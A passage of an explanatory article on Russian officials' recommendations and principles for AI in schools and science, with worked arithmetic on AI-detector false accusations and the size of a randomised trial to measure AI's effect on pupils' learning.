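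The ministry gives teachers far more freedom to use AI than it gives pupils. Teachers can use it to prepare lesson notes, tests and presentations, adapt material for children with disabilities, analyse marks and write reports. But they must check every fact, make sure the material suits the curriculum and the children's age, label it as made with AI, and tell parents that they use AI. Teachers still make the final decision and bear the responsibility.

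An experienced teacher can do that checking because she has written hundreds of lessons. A new teacher who has AI write her lessons from the first week may never learn what makes a lesson work, but she still has to check them. The recommendations address this problem for pupils but not for new teachers.

Under the ministry's rules, teachers should not upload personal data, marks, pupils' work or internal documents to AI services, and need separate consent from parents for anything that could identify a child. Yet the ministry also lets them use AI to analyse marks and to check whether pupils' work was written by AI, which requires giving the detector the work. Schools can probably avoid this conflict by removing names or by using the state's own systems, which the ministry prefers along with services built on Russian models.

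The ministry is right to leave the grade to the teacher whatever a detector finds. Suppose 5 pupils in a class of 25 hand in AI-written essays, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it will flag four of the five cheats and one of the 20 honest pupils, so one accusation in five is false. Teachers' own judgement may not be much better. Two thirds of Russian teachers believed in 2025 that they could tell a pupil's text from an AI's, according to another headline on Govorit Moskva's site, but that doesn't show how often they are right.

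### Four principles from a deputy prime minister

On 9 October Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko named four principles for introducing AI into Russian science and education, at a technology forum in Innopolis. RIA Novosti lists them:

1. preserving critical thinking skills
2. reducing inequality in education
3. making the results of assessment more reliable
4. preserving traditional values

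Everyone talks about the first, he said, and the president warns officials about it. So Putin evidently sees a danger to people's thinking, despite what the 11 August headline suggested. The word "preserving" suits adults who already have these skills, but children still have to acquire them, so preserving skills is not enough for a school.

Chernyshenko explained the second principle by saying that AI can widen the gap between people who know how to use technology and people who don't. Teaching everyone to use it would narrow that gap but might open another. In the repeated fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, everyone with an assistant had the same one, but those who mainly asked it for answers later did worse than those who asked for hints. Giving people the same assistant therefore does not guarantee that they will learn equally well, and pupils who already like a subject may be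 the most likely to ask for hints.

The third principle is the most practical, because without reliable assessment nobody can tell whether the first is being met. If pupils use AI for graded work at home, their marks can rise while their skills decline, as practice scores rose in Turkey. The fourth refers to "traditional values", a stock phrase in Russian politics, and Chernyshenko was not quoted on how AI might endanger them.

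RIA Novosti's report mentions no law, decree or order containing the principles, and no agency that would enforce them. As reported, the principles describe what the government wants but don't legally bind schools or laboratories.

### A proposal to measure the effects

On 10 November the presidium of the Council for Science and Education, its steering group, discussed AI in schools and universities. Medvedev now sounded much closer to Fursenko. He said that AI offers fantastic possibilities and that everyone had easily learned to get answers from it, but warned against letting it destroy creativity and independent thought. According to Govorit Moskva, he complained that nobody makes their own presentations any more. He gave no figures for this claim, which is surely an exaggeration.

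He said AI must not replace the educational process, in remarks that RIA Novosti also reported. According to Vesti, he proposed on MAX that teachers get extra training and that the state revise its educational standards and teaching methods. He also proposed that the state monitor how AI use affects the cognitive abilities and emotional state of pupils and students.

The last of these could do the most good, because Russia would no longer have to rely on experiments from Turkey and the United States. But if pupils' scores fell over the next five years, monitoring alone would not show whether AI was the cause, since phones, a shortage of teachers or a change in the test could also explain the drop. To find out, officials would need to introduce AI earlier in some classes, chosen at random, than in others, and test all the pupils without AI.

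Such a trial need not be large. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a loss as big as the one in Turkey, 0.19 standard deviations, at the usual 5% level of significance. If they assign pupils one by one, the number they need in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.19² ≈ 434.

Assigning whole classes is easier but takes more pupils, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results. If a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, and each class has 25 pupils, the trial needs 3.4 times as many pupils, or about 1,480 pupils (59 classes) in each group. The total of 118 classes is manageable for a country that can send recommendations to all its schools.

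All these measures concern schools and universities. They don't give employers a reason to hire junior engineers or give senior engineers time to teach them, although Fursenko's second warning was about this problem. An education ministry can do little about it, and a subsidy for apprenticeships would have to come from another part of the government.

### AI as a co-author

Chernyshenko said on 27 November at AI Journey, a Russian AI conference, that AI is unlikely to replace scientists very soon. But he said that powerful models working as agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, are already changing how scientists search for results. He called "AI as co-author of scientific discoveries" the main trend of 2026, RIA Novosti reported.

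This was a week after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and "co-author" fairly describes Claude's part in it. Expecting a co-author is also healthier than the expectation Fursenko criticised in August, because a co-author does not do the job alone.

Professors have often written papers with graduate students, who ran the calculations and learned how to choose the next problem from the professors' corrections of their mistakes. If AI does the students' share of the work, professors may publish more papers but train fewer scientists.
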